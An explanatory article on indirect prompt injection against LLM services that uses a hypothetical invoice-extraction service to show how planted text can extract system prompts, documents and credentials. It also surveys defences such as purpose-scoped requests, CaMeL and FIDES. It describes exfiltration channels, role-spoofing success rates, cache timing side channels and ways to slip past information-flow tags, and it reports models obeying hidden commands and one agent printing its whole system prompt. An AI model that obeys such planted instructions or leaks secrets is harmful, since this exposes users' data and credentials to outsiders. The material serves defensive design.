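# Documents that ask an AI service for its secrets: prompt injection aimed at system prompts, other documents and connector credentials

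## How a document can ask an AI service for its secrets

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. The attacker puts instructions into something the model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from the developer or the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants those instructions in content that somebody else gives the model, such as an email, a web page or a PDF. The aim may be to skew a summary or send fraudulent mail. The planted text may also tell the model to reveal the service's own instructions, other documents the model can access, or the credentials of connected accounts.

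### An invoice service and its wide request

Suppose a small company sells a service that captures invoices. A user connects a mailbox, and the service watches for messages with an invoice attached. A language model extracts the vendor, date and amount, and the service writes them into the user's accounts. The company sends each model request to a provider, a separate firm that runs the model and returns text.

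The task needs one document and one short instruction. A developer may still send a good deal more, because background material can improve the answers and because one general-purpose request is less work to build than several narrow ones. A wide request for this service might look like this:

| Part of the request | What it holds | Why a developer might include it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the developer's instructions, placed before everything else | The answer format, and a rule that invoices under $5,000 need no manager's approval | It steers every answer |
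| 20 recent documents | The user's latest invoices and the emails around them | The model can match vendor names and spot duplicates |
| Tool descriptions | Functions the model can ask the service to run: search the mailbox, open a web address, send a reply | The model can look up missing details |
| Connector secret | The access token that opens the user's mailbox | Tool calls can carry it without further code |
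| The new invoice | The text of this morning's attachment | It is the only part the task concerns |

The system prompt, the tool descriptions and the secret are part of the hidden context, which the model receives but the user doesn't see. The new invoice comes from outside, as did most of the twenty older documents. A hostile invoice therefore keeps being included in the model's input for as long as it is among the most recent documents.

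### Why the model may follow the invoice

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a set of formatting rules, the chat template, joins all of these parts into the single sequence of tokens that the model receives. These tokens are short units of text, unrelated to the mailbox's access token. Special markers show where each message begins and ends, and a label after the marker gives its role: system, user, assistant or tool. Ordinary text cannot produce the genuine markers, so a model could in principle use the labels to tell an invoice from a request. The labels help less if the developer pastes the invoice into the same message as the request, since both then carry the same label.

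Providers also train models to rank the roles, with the developer above the user and the user above the output of tools. This makes a model more likely to obey the right party, but it isn't a barrier of the kind that databases have. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difference in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and David C doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely.

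Tests show that models can mistake text in a document for instructions, though newer models resist crude attempts much better. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) covered nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not separate them either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave an agent (a model that acts through tools) a web page to summarise and a local file of secrets, and hid a command in the page telling the agent to upload the file. A plain command worked in 0 to 2% of trials on all the models but one, where it worked in 26%. When the page also carried text imitating the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70%.

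Ye and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical text under different role labels so the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect. Text written like a user's but labelled as tool output still registered as user text at 76 to 88% on four models. In a further 1,000 attempts to extract a file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied only the wording around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

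Results on larger commercial models point the same way. Edelman and colleagues compared how often six models carried out a malicious task when the user requested it and when the same task arrived in a tool's output, disguised as a user's message. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of the user's requests and 29.7% of the disguised ones. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished between the two best, but its compliance rate for the disguised version was still 63% of its rate for the user. These trials let the attacker insert any characters, with no filtering by the tool, and they measured impersonation rather than theft of secrets. They show that a determined imitation can defeat the labels, but not how often an ordinary malicious document, such as an invoice, would succeed.

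This may not be a permanent property of language models, although the National Cyber Security Centre's post suggests it is. Edelman and colleagues point out that a very small network could track roles correctly by looking only at the genuine markers. They argue that models fail to learn this because style and position identify the speaker just as well in ordinary training conversations. They also built a detector that reads the model's internal activity, and it separated clean conversations from spoofed ones almost perfectly. A provider could run such a detector, but the invoice company could not because it sees only the text that comes back.

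### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the service, who types the instruction and reads the reply. If a customer of the invoice company got the model to print its system prompt, the customer would be a direct attacker and the company would be the victim. An indirect attacker doesn't need an account, because anyone who knows the user's address can send an invoice, which the service will pick up automatically. The harm then falls on the user as well as the company.

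*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and classified the ways to deliver it. An attacker can leave text on a page or in a file for a model to retrieve, send it to the model by email, or trick users into pasting it in. The researchers found that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, acted on web page text that was invisible to people viewing the page. Other documents can hide text too. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. Similarly, a bookkeeper who glances at an invoice containing hidden text may find nothing wrong with it.

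### Reading a secret and getting it out

A direct attacker can see the model's reply, but the sender of a hostile invoice cannot. If the model copies the connector secret into the vendor field, the secret ends up in the user's own accounts. That is a fault and may leave further copies in logs, but the attacker gains nothing without an outbound channel, meaning any route by which text from the model can reach them.

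A tool that sends email is the obvious channel for getting a secret out. Greshake and colleagues noted that tools that seem only to read can also serve, because a search query or a request for a web address carries text to whoever runs the other end. Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed these attacks since 2022, adds images and clickable links in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A channel can exist even where the model has no tools. If the invoice service shows the model's answer on a web page that loads images automatically, the address of an image can carry data out. A service that emails each vendor a confirmation quoting the extracted fields would also send any secret the model had put in those fields.

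Willison has collected more than a dozen such attacks on commercial products from 2023 to 2025. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the outbound route. This suggests that blocking the route is easier than stopping a model from following planted instructions.

### What the attacker may be after

**The system prompt.** OWASP, an open-source security community, ranks the main risks in applications that use language models. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* lists what a system prompt may reveal: business limits, such as a bank's ceiling on daily transfers; the rules by which the model refuses requests; the names and permissions of user roles; and keys or passwords that should never have been there. In the invoice service, a fraudster who learned that invoices under $5,000 pass without review could bill $4,900 to avoid it. OWASP considers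 such underlying weaknesses the real danger, rather than disclosure of the prompt's wording. Whether developers should treat that wording as secret at all is a separate question.

**Other documents.** The twenty recent documents contain prices, bank details and correspondence, and a supplier might pay well to see a rival's quotation. They belong to the user whose invoice the model is reading, and the model can reach them because the developer put them in the request or gave it a tool that searches the mailbox. Another customer's documents can be exposed by a failure elsewhere in the service, such as a search index that mixes customers together, a cache that returns the wrong person's text, or a tool with access to the company's whole store. According to an article that the trade publication SC Media produced with OWASP, an attacker may be able to infer what other customers' documents contain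 in such shared systems even where the login checks work. Sending fewer documents protects the user's own mail, while the code that fetches text should keep customers apart before the model receives any.

An attacker who steals a connector's access token can keep using it outside the AI service, whereas a stolen document exposes only its own contents. With a token for a mailbox, for example, the attacker can open the mailbox from another computer, without the model, until the token expires or someone revokes it. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, gives the example of a key placed in a tool's description, which an attacker extracts and uses for much more than the developer intended.

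Taking the token out of the text prevents that theft, but an attacker may not need the token. If the model can call a mailbox tool, a planted instruction can get it to search the mailbox, and the service adds the credential to the request. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a component with high privileges that acts for someone with low ones. David C describes language models as inherently confusable and advises using ordinary code to limit what the deputy can do.

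### Three conditions for a leak

A secret leaks to an outsider only if three things hold together. The secret is within the model's reach, in the request itself or behind a tool. The model follows the planted instruction. An outbound channel exists. As a formula,

P(leak) = P(reach) × P(follow, given reach) × P(channel, given both).

If any factor is zero, so is the product. A developer can make the first factor zero for a given secret by never sending it and attaching no tool that can fetch it. This is the idea behind a purpose-scoped request, which carries only what a single task needs. Ordinary code can make the third factor zero by restricting where data may go. The second factor depends on the model's behaviour, and training can reduce it but not to zero.

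The risk of a leak can be high even when the middle factor is small, because an attacker can easily send many invoices. Suppose a secret is within reach, a channel is open and the model follows a planted instruction 2% of the time. If the attempts were independent, 100 hostile invoices would produce at least one leak with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once may keep failing on the same model, but an attacker can vary the text.

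Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025 is similar. It names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The first and last match reach and channel, although readers may not think of a system prompt or a key as "private data". Willison lists exposure to the attacker's text instead of "the model follows the instruction", and assumes that an exposed model will eventually comply. This makes the trifecta a good checklist, because a developer or user can inspect all three capabilities before any attack happens. Treating compliance as a separate condition allows for experiments that measure how often models comply.

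The invoice service has to read strangers' documents, so it cannot give up untrusted content. Under both versions, it must instead limit what the model can reach and where the output can go. A mailbox connector makes this harder because it may supply the entire trifecta by itself. It holds private messages, receives text from anyone, and can often send mail.

### From prompt leaking to hidden context exposure

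Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. That same year, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro divided such attacks by goal. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job, and in prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print some or all of its system prompt. In both, the attacker was assumed to type the input directly.

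Greshake and colleagues removed that assumption in February 2023. They built mock applications with search, email, an address book and a memory, and attacked both these and Bing Chat. In one demonstration, planted text led the model to get a user's name through friendly conversation and put it in a link for the user to click. In another, a mock email assistant passed the planted text on to the user's contacts. These were single demonstrations without success rates, but they showed that an outsider with no access to a service could both steer its model and receive data from it.

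OWASP added "System Prompt Leakage" to its 2025 list, in seventh place. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reports that practitioners had asked for the entry after incidents in which prompts leaked. OWASP (2026) released the next edition on August 3, 2026, and for the first time checked the list against recorded incidents. This edition replaced the entry with "Hidden Context Exposure", in eighth place, which applies when an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs context that the application does not show to users. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security company Invicti, explains that this context includes the system prompt, developer instructions, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions.

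The wider category covers leaks that the older one would have missed. For example, an attacker who learns only the names and parameters of the invoice service's tools has stolen no credential, but now knows which tools a later injection should call. OWASP therefore treats exposure as amplifying other attacks. It grades severity from informational, where the context holds nothing sensitive, to critical, where it holds working credentials. The user's own twenty invoices fit the category poorly because they are not secret from the user. Their loss to an outsider fits better under the list's second entry, sensitive information disclosure.

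The advice accompanying the new list is to design systems as if hidden context can be discovered. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, went further in OWASP's September 2026 announcement, saying that people securing AI should assume it "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls on what it can access and do.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Some of these controls can be judged from their design, because a model cannot leak a secret that the service never sent it. Only experiments can show how often a model reveals the secrets it does hold. Some experiments test how well a prompt that forbids disclosure holds up against people who try to break it. The nearest equivalent for documents is a trial that places a harmless, made-up secret beside a hostile text and measures the attack success rate for particular models and attacks. Tests of credential vaults and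 of log redaction (masking sensitive values before storage) check whether secrets stay out of places where they do not belong.

Demonstrations on commercial assistants prove that all three conditions have occurred together in a real product, but they do not measure how often this happens. Incident counts are a better guide to frequency in ordinary use, though they include only what somebody noticed and reported. Providers' retention terms matter for the wide request even when no invoice is malicious, because they determine who keeps a copy of the request after the answer is returned, and for how long.

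## What limiting the request rules out by design

The invoice service needs the vendor, date and amount from one attachment, and a purpose-scoped request is enough to get them. Here, that request is an extraction call. The model reads the invoice and returns the three values, and ordinary code does everything else.

### Rebuilding the invoice request

Each part of the wide request either shrinks or moves out of the model's reach:

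| Part of the wide request | In the purpose-scoped request | What takes over its job |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the $5,000 rule | A short description of three fields | Code that routes approvals |
| 20 recent documents | Absent | Code that matches vendors and finds duplicates |
| Tool descriptions | Absent | Code that fetches the attachment before the call |
| Connector secret | Absent | The same fetching code, which keeps the token |
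| The new invoice | Present | The model still reads it |

After the model has answered, code can compare the vendor with the user's vendor list and search for an earlier entry with the same details. Code may do this less well, because a model is more likely than a simple comparison to recognise "Acme Ltd" and "ACME (UK) Limited" as one company. The approval rule works just as well in code, since the $5,000 limit doesn't affect what an invoice contains. The mailbox token can be kept in a credential vault, a separate store that adds it to outgoing requests without showing it to the model.

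The developer also switches off memory (text carried over from earlier calls) and retrieval (text that a search adds to the request). The call then has a bounded context, meaning the developer can list in advance everything the model will receive.

The reply needs a fixed form. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer structured output modes, in which the developer supplies a list of fields and types and the provider's software makes the reply match it. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions in these modes and found that they suit short, simple forms but can lower accuracy on complex ones. A 369-field form for company filings never produced valid output. A form with only three fields should not have these problems.

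Code then checks the reply before storing it. The amount must be a positive number, the date must exist, and the vendor's name must fit a length limit. A stricter check compares each value with the source. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values from Coronary Angiography* (2026) used pattern matching to discard any measurement that did not appear in the original medical report. On an invoice, the same check would catch an amount the model made up.

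### The independence argument

Call the short prompt P, the invoice D, and some other document X, such as a rival supplier's quotation in the same mailbox. The model's reply R also depends on chance, because services usually pick each token partly at random. Call that randomness U. If nothing else enters the computation, then

R = f(P, D, U),

where f stands for whatever the model does with its input. Suppose also that U is independent of P, D and X together. Once P and D are fixed, only U can change the reply, and U has no connection with X. In the notation of information theory,

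I(X; R | P, D) = 0, and therefore I(X; R) ≤ I(X; P, D).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The equation means that someone who already knows the prompt and the invoice learns nothing more about the quotation from the reply. The inequality means that the reply cannot reveal more about the quotation than the prompt and the invoice do together.

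None of this depends on f. Even if the model obeys every instruction in a hostile invoice, it cannot copy out the quotation, because it never received the quotation. Provided its assumptions hold, this argument covers every possible attack text and every model, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks and models tested.

The result is a simple case of noninterference, a long-established standard in computer security. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines it as the requirement that an outside observer sees the same thing in any two runs that differ only in their secrets. Dongol considers this too strict for most useful agents. For example, a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell strangers when its user is free, so what they see must depend on private data. An extraction call doesn't need to reveal the quotation to anyone, so it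 can meet the standard and still do its job.

The prompt and the invoice may contain part of X. An invoice that quotes last year's contract price will expose that price to the model. Less obviously, worked examples in the prompt can also contain part of X. Such examples often improve extraction, and one version of the prompt in the coronary study included three sample reports with the correct answers. If the invoice company used real customers' invoices as samples, the model would read them alongside every hostile invoice, a problem the company could avoid by using invented samples.

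### How the assumptions fail in practice

A request can contain more than the developer intended. The library used to call the model may add earlier messages or search results by default, and a colleague may later switch on memory to improve accuracy. Material the developer meant to leave out then enters the request through a setting that nobody reviewed as a security change. The developer can guard against this by testing the exact text sent to the model, rather than the code meant to produce it.

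Batching causes the same failure more visibly. A developer may put fifty invoices into one request to avoid paying for the same instructions fifty times. A hostile invoice in that batch shares a context with the other 49, and if they belong to several users, its instructions can reach other users' data. Providers also process many customers' requests together on the same hardware, and the argument still holds only if each customer's computation stays separate.

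The argument also fails if the company fine-tunes a model on its customers' invoices, because f itself then depends on X, and a reply may contain details that appear in neither the prompt nor the document. The same applies if the provider trains on the requests it receives. Whether it may do so depends on its contract and retention terms.

Caches are harder for the developer to see. To save work, a model server can store its partial results for the beginning of one request and reuse them when another begins the same way. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, timed a small open model on requests that shared an opening of 2,119 tokens. The first token of the reply arrived after 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed everything, and after 32.8 milliseconds when it reused stored results. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a guess and learn from the delay whether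 someone else recently sent the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) cites several earlier attacks that recovered users' inputs this way.

In such an attack, X affects the timing of the reply but not its content. Current servers compare text in blocks of 16 tokens, which usually makes it impractical to rebuild an unknown document token by token. Confirming a guess is much easier. Addagada points out that when requests follow a known template, a single request can test whether a particular account number is in the cache. The attacker needs an account on the same system and a precise clock, so a rival customer is better placed to carry out the attack than the sender of an invoice.

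A semantic cache is riskier still, because it stores finished answers and returns one whenever a new request is similar enough to an old one. If two customers have nearly identical invoices from the same vendor, one could receive the other's answer and see the other's figures. For caches that need an exact match, Addagada proposes mixing a secret value for each customer into the lookup key, so that no customer's request can match another's. The server software vLLM already has a setting for this. Semantic caches need a separate index for each customer instead. Addagada confirmed the timing difference on real hardware but tested the defence only in simulation.

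The checks in code can also let X back in. If the duplicate check fails and the service calls the model again with a message that names the earlier invoice, that message becomes part of the prompt. An automatic "duplicate" reply to the sender would leak information without involving the model, since a supplier could submit guesses in a rival's name and learn which invoices exist. A rejected reply should therefore go to a person, and the sender should get the same acknowledgement whether or not the reply is rejected.

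### Keeping users apart

Some features do need retrieval. A user may ask which invoices are overdue, for example, and the service has to search that user's records to answer. It can keep a separate search index for each user, or one shared index that labels every entry with its owner's name and uses code to filter each search by owner. Separate indexes are safer because a programmer who forgets the filter on a shared index exposes every customer's text, while a search of one user's index can find only that user's text.

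In both arrangements the service should take the user's identity from the login session and never from the model's output, which a hostile document can influence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a booking assistant by giving the agent exactly the access rights of the user it serves, so even a malicious user gains nothing by manipulating it. For the same reason, a separate mailbox token for each user, read-only if the service never sends mail, is safer than a master token that opens every customer's mailbox.

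Only a bounded context protects the twenty older documents. Isolation between users does not, because the documents belong to the same user as the hostile invoice.

### What remains exposed

The prompt is still in the call, so a hostile invoice may get the model to repeat it. This matters little because the prompt only describes three fields. The invoice's content, which may be confidential between the vendor and the user, is also exposed. The provider receives it and may keep a copy, and any part of it may appear in the reply.

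False values are a bigger problem for this service. A fraudulent sender can print the wrong amount, and hidden text can give the model a different amount from the one a bookkeeper sees. Comparing the reply with the source document doesn't help, because the attacker wrote that document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar limit in their example of an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files. An attacker can still get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but could achieve the same by sending a real invoice. The defence against false values is to compare the invoice with a purchase order and confirm any change of bank details by another route, as businesses did before language models.

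Links are dangerous if a later program opens them. If the form had a field for the vendor's website, and the accounts software fetched a preview of each site, an attacker could use an invoice to choose which server the software contacts and to put any text from the call into the address. After an extraction call, that text can only come from the prompt and the invoice, but the preview software may run on a network with access to more valuable things. An allow-list of destinations, enforced by ordinary code, stops this without judging the content. *The Framing Gap* (2026) favours such lists for that reason, and also favours keeping secrets away from the component that reads the document. A list is of little use, however, where the service must reach arbitrary addresses.

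The most serious remaining risk is that a later agent with tools will read the output. Suppose the vendor field contains an instruction, and a bookkeeping assistant with access to the mailbox reads it. The extraction call had nothing to steal, but its output has passed the instruction to an assistant that could leak the contents of the mailbox.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three cooperating agents. Each agent used CaMeL, a defence that hides tool results from the model that plans the agent's actions. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents handled the planted text safely. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming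 from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

To fix this, they passed the request and the data separately, with software that refuses any request containing text from a tool. They ran 949 attack trials on each of five models. The attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never when the agents also kept data separate from requests. In the invoice service, the vendor's name should therefore reach any later agent as a labelled value that that agent's planning model cannot read.

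### How much a reply can carry

A fixed output form also limits how fast a secret could leak. Suppose a developer has left a 160-bit access token in the prompt, and a hostile invoice gets the model to encode it in the reply. If the only output is an expense category with eight allowed values, each reply carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The attacker needs at least 54 calls (160 ÷ 3, rounded up) and has to see the category every time. If the output is a 200-character free-text field, one call is enough, because the token is only 40 characters long in hexadecimal.

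Number fields fall in between. An amount field that accepts anything up to $9,999,999.99 has a billion possible values, so it can carry about 30 bits per call and could leak the token in six calls. If code also requires the amount to appear in the invoice, the attacker has to list the possible amounts there in advance. An invoice listing 1,024 different amounts would look very odd, but it would let the model signal 10 bits by choosing one, and the token would then take 16 calls.

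These figures are minimums that assume a perfectly obedient model. They matter most for services that cannot remove everything confidential from the request. The purpose-scoped version contains no token to encode, so the size of the output field does not affect its safety.

Restricting the types of data that pass between models can block injected instructions but may still let secrets through. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a model that reads untrusted text pass only four types of value to a model that acts: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Their shopping agent, for example, receives each product review as two scores, which cannot contain an injected command. The attack success rate fell to zero in their case studies, though they treat misleading values as out of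 scope. An integer without an upper limit could still hold the whole 160-bit token, so a developer who is worried about theft has to limit its range as well as its type.

### Patterns for services that must act

An assistant that sends mail or changes records needs more than extraction calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for such agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They support the patterns with ten worked designs rather than experiments.

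Of the paper's patterns, context minimization is the closest to a purpose-scoped request. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the customer's message, so the model doesn't see the instruction when it writes its answer. Because the paper's version removes the user's own words, it mainly addresses direct injection. The invoice service applies the same idea to background documents, which it removes before the call instead of halfway through the task.

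In another pattern, map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers. An agent that forwards this month's invoices to the accounts department would ask only whether each file is an invoice, and accept only yes or no. A hostile file can then affect its own answer but not how other files are handled. This protection is lost if the model that writes the covering email also reads the files.

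The more general version is the dual LLM pattern, a planner/reader split that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address, for example, ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the software send a message to that address without seeing it.

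Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the quarantined model can still follow injected instructions, and that if it holds sensitive material while drafting a reply, the draft may contain that material in disguised form. The quarantined model's context therefore also needs to be limited.

A simpler option is to take an agent's tools away when it starts reading. Dongol formally proves that this meets a standard weaker than noninterference. The standard compares the agent with an imaginary copy that does the same task but never obeys untrusted text, and it counts only the leaks that the copy would not have. A calendar assistant that sends its user's availability to an attacker passes, since a genuine meeting request would have got the same answer, but it fails if it adds a password reset code.

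Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, by the time of its first untrusted read, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. An agent that gives up its tools only after reading the email can still leak what it remembers from earlier work. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. It covers what an attacker learns from the content and order of messages, but not from their timing. An extraction call satisfies the condition because it never has any tools.

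### CaMeL and information-flow labels

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, develops the planner/reader split into a full system. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model like any other function.

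Separating the planning model from the quarantined model does not stop an attacker from changing the data a plan uses. One plan in the CaMeL paper reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address and sends a message there. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, but can supply a different address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. A policy against sending messages to addresses taken from untrusted text would block this attack.

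*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which uses similar labels. One label marks a value as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Another lists who may read the value. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The agent can take a consequential action only if untrusted text did not influence the decision, and it can send data only to people allowed to read that data.

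FIDES stores untrusted text under a label, as the dual LLM pattern does, but lets the planner query a quarantined model for a restricted answer. It applies the output-form calculation by ranking answers by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text, and enforces limits on them in software. For example, a developer might let a yes or no from a stranger's email influence whether the agent creates a calendar entry, but bar free text from the same email from doing so.

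Both systems give a weaker guarantee than the one in the independence argument. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data cannot flow directly into anything an attacker can see. The attacker may still infer something about the data from the agent's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because full noninterference would prevent an agent from doing almost anything visible after reading a secret.

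CaMeL had no formal proof, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for information to slip past its tags. A program can reveal that a bank balance is high by skipping a step, because CaMeL only tags the steps that run. Each refusal by the policy also reveals one bit, so a loop that keeps retrying after refusals can leak a whole secret. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that prevents both leaks, and checked the proof by computer. The guarantee still depends on the labels and policies a developer chooses. Attacks on the agent they built with the language succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

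False values remain a problem here. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner has to write out every branch in advance, including what to do about a cookie notice. In an attack they call branch steering, the researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its own plan, clicked on the notice and went to an attacker's site. With the defence, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

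### What the stronger designs cost

Most of the evidence on cost comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat software. Costa and colleagues measured the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Task suite | No defence | Labels and policies added to a basic agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
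| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers examined and rejected.

CaMeL's results depend heavily on the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes the original figures. With OpenAI's o4-mini, CaMeL completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks, depending on the suite, and let through one attack in 963. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed about half the tasks in three suites but only 1.4% in the travel suite. In an adapted rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

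Newer models cope better with having to plan without seeing the data. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures leave out part of the drop in performance. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

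*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) objects that these comparisons ignore the human approvals that undefended agents need. In real products such agents ask a person to approve each consequential action, but benchmarks count the task as done without counting the approvals. With no approvals allowed, a basic agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. The paper's successor to FIDES, Prudentia, completed 59.1%. It tells the planning model what the policies are, so that the model can avoid plans they would block. On this measure the labels save work, although the comparison assumes that people would otherwise check every action properly.

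CaMeL may refuse an action at the end of a long task, after the agent has already spent money and changed records. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole program against the policies before it runs and sending any violation back to the planner for another attempt. The check has to simplify loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

### The case for broad context

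The main objection to narrow requests is that people want assistants that can do many things. A useful assistant might look through old mail, notice that a supplier has changed its prices and write to ask why, and nobody could list in advance the documents it would need. Removing tools can make such an assistant much less useful. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a defence that discards all tools not obviously needed for the request. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it blocked every attack but cut the share of completed tasks from 86.6% to 25.0%.

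The objection holds for tasks in which the untrusted text determines what happens next. Costa and colleagues classed only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but 44% of its banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES deliberately blocks them. "Pay whatever this invoice asks for" is such a task, and no design of the request can make it safe because the task itself is to obey the document.

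Reading an invoice, by contrast, takes the same steps whatever the document contains: fetch the attachment, extract three fields, check them and store them. The model makes no choice that needs a tool, and the older documents only help with matching, which code can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend building agents for specific applications, because they doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current language models.

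This advice is for developers. Willison notes that it doesn't help people who connect their own mix of tools to a general assistant, since no developer has decided what each task needs. The invoice service could still offer both kinds of product by extracting fields with narrow calls and providing a separate assistant for questions about the accounts, at a higher risk that customers choose to accept. Injected instructions could then reach the assistant through the stored vendor names and descriptions, which strangers wrote and the assistant will read.

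## Experiments on telling a model to keep its prompt secret

The prompt in the invoice service's extraction call contains nothing worth hiding. Other services' prompts include business rules, tool descriptions or wording they would rather keep from rivals. Many developers add a disclosure prohibition, which is an instruction in the prompt not to reveal certain content. This takes one sentence and no new code, but the model can still read the content, so the protection depends on how the model behaves.

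### How a prohibition is meant to work

A model that hasn't been told to keep its system prompt secret may reveal it when asked. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to show its system prompt, and it printed all 6,973 tokens. If the developer has told the model to keep the prompt secret, the model has to choose between that instruction and the user's request.

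Instruction-priority training is meant to make a model prefer the developer's instructions when others conflict with them. The model learns from examples of such conflicts to rank the developer first, then the user, then any document. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, who observed that models often gave a developer's prompt no more weight than text from strangers. Wallace and colleagues found that the training made models more robust, though it can still fail on attacks unlike those in the examples.

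Providers' published rules for their models follow the same order. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that every instruction has an authority level, and that the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier edition of the spec ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and had models ignore instructions in untrusted data by default.

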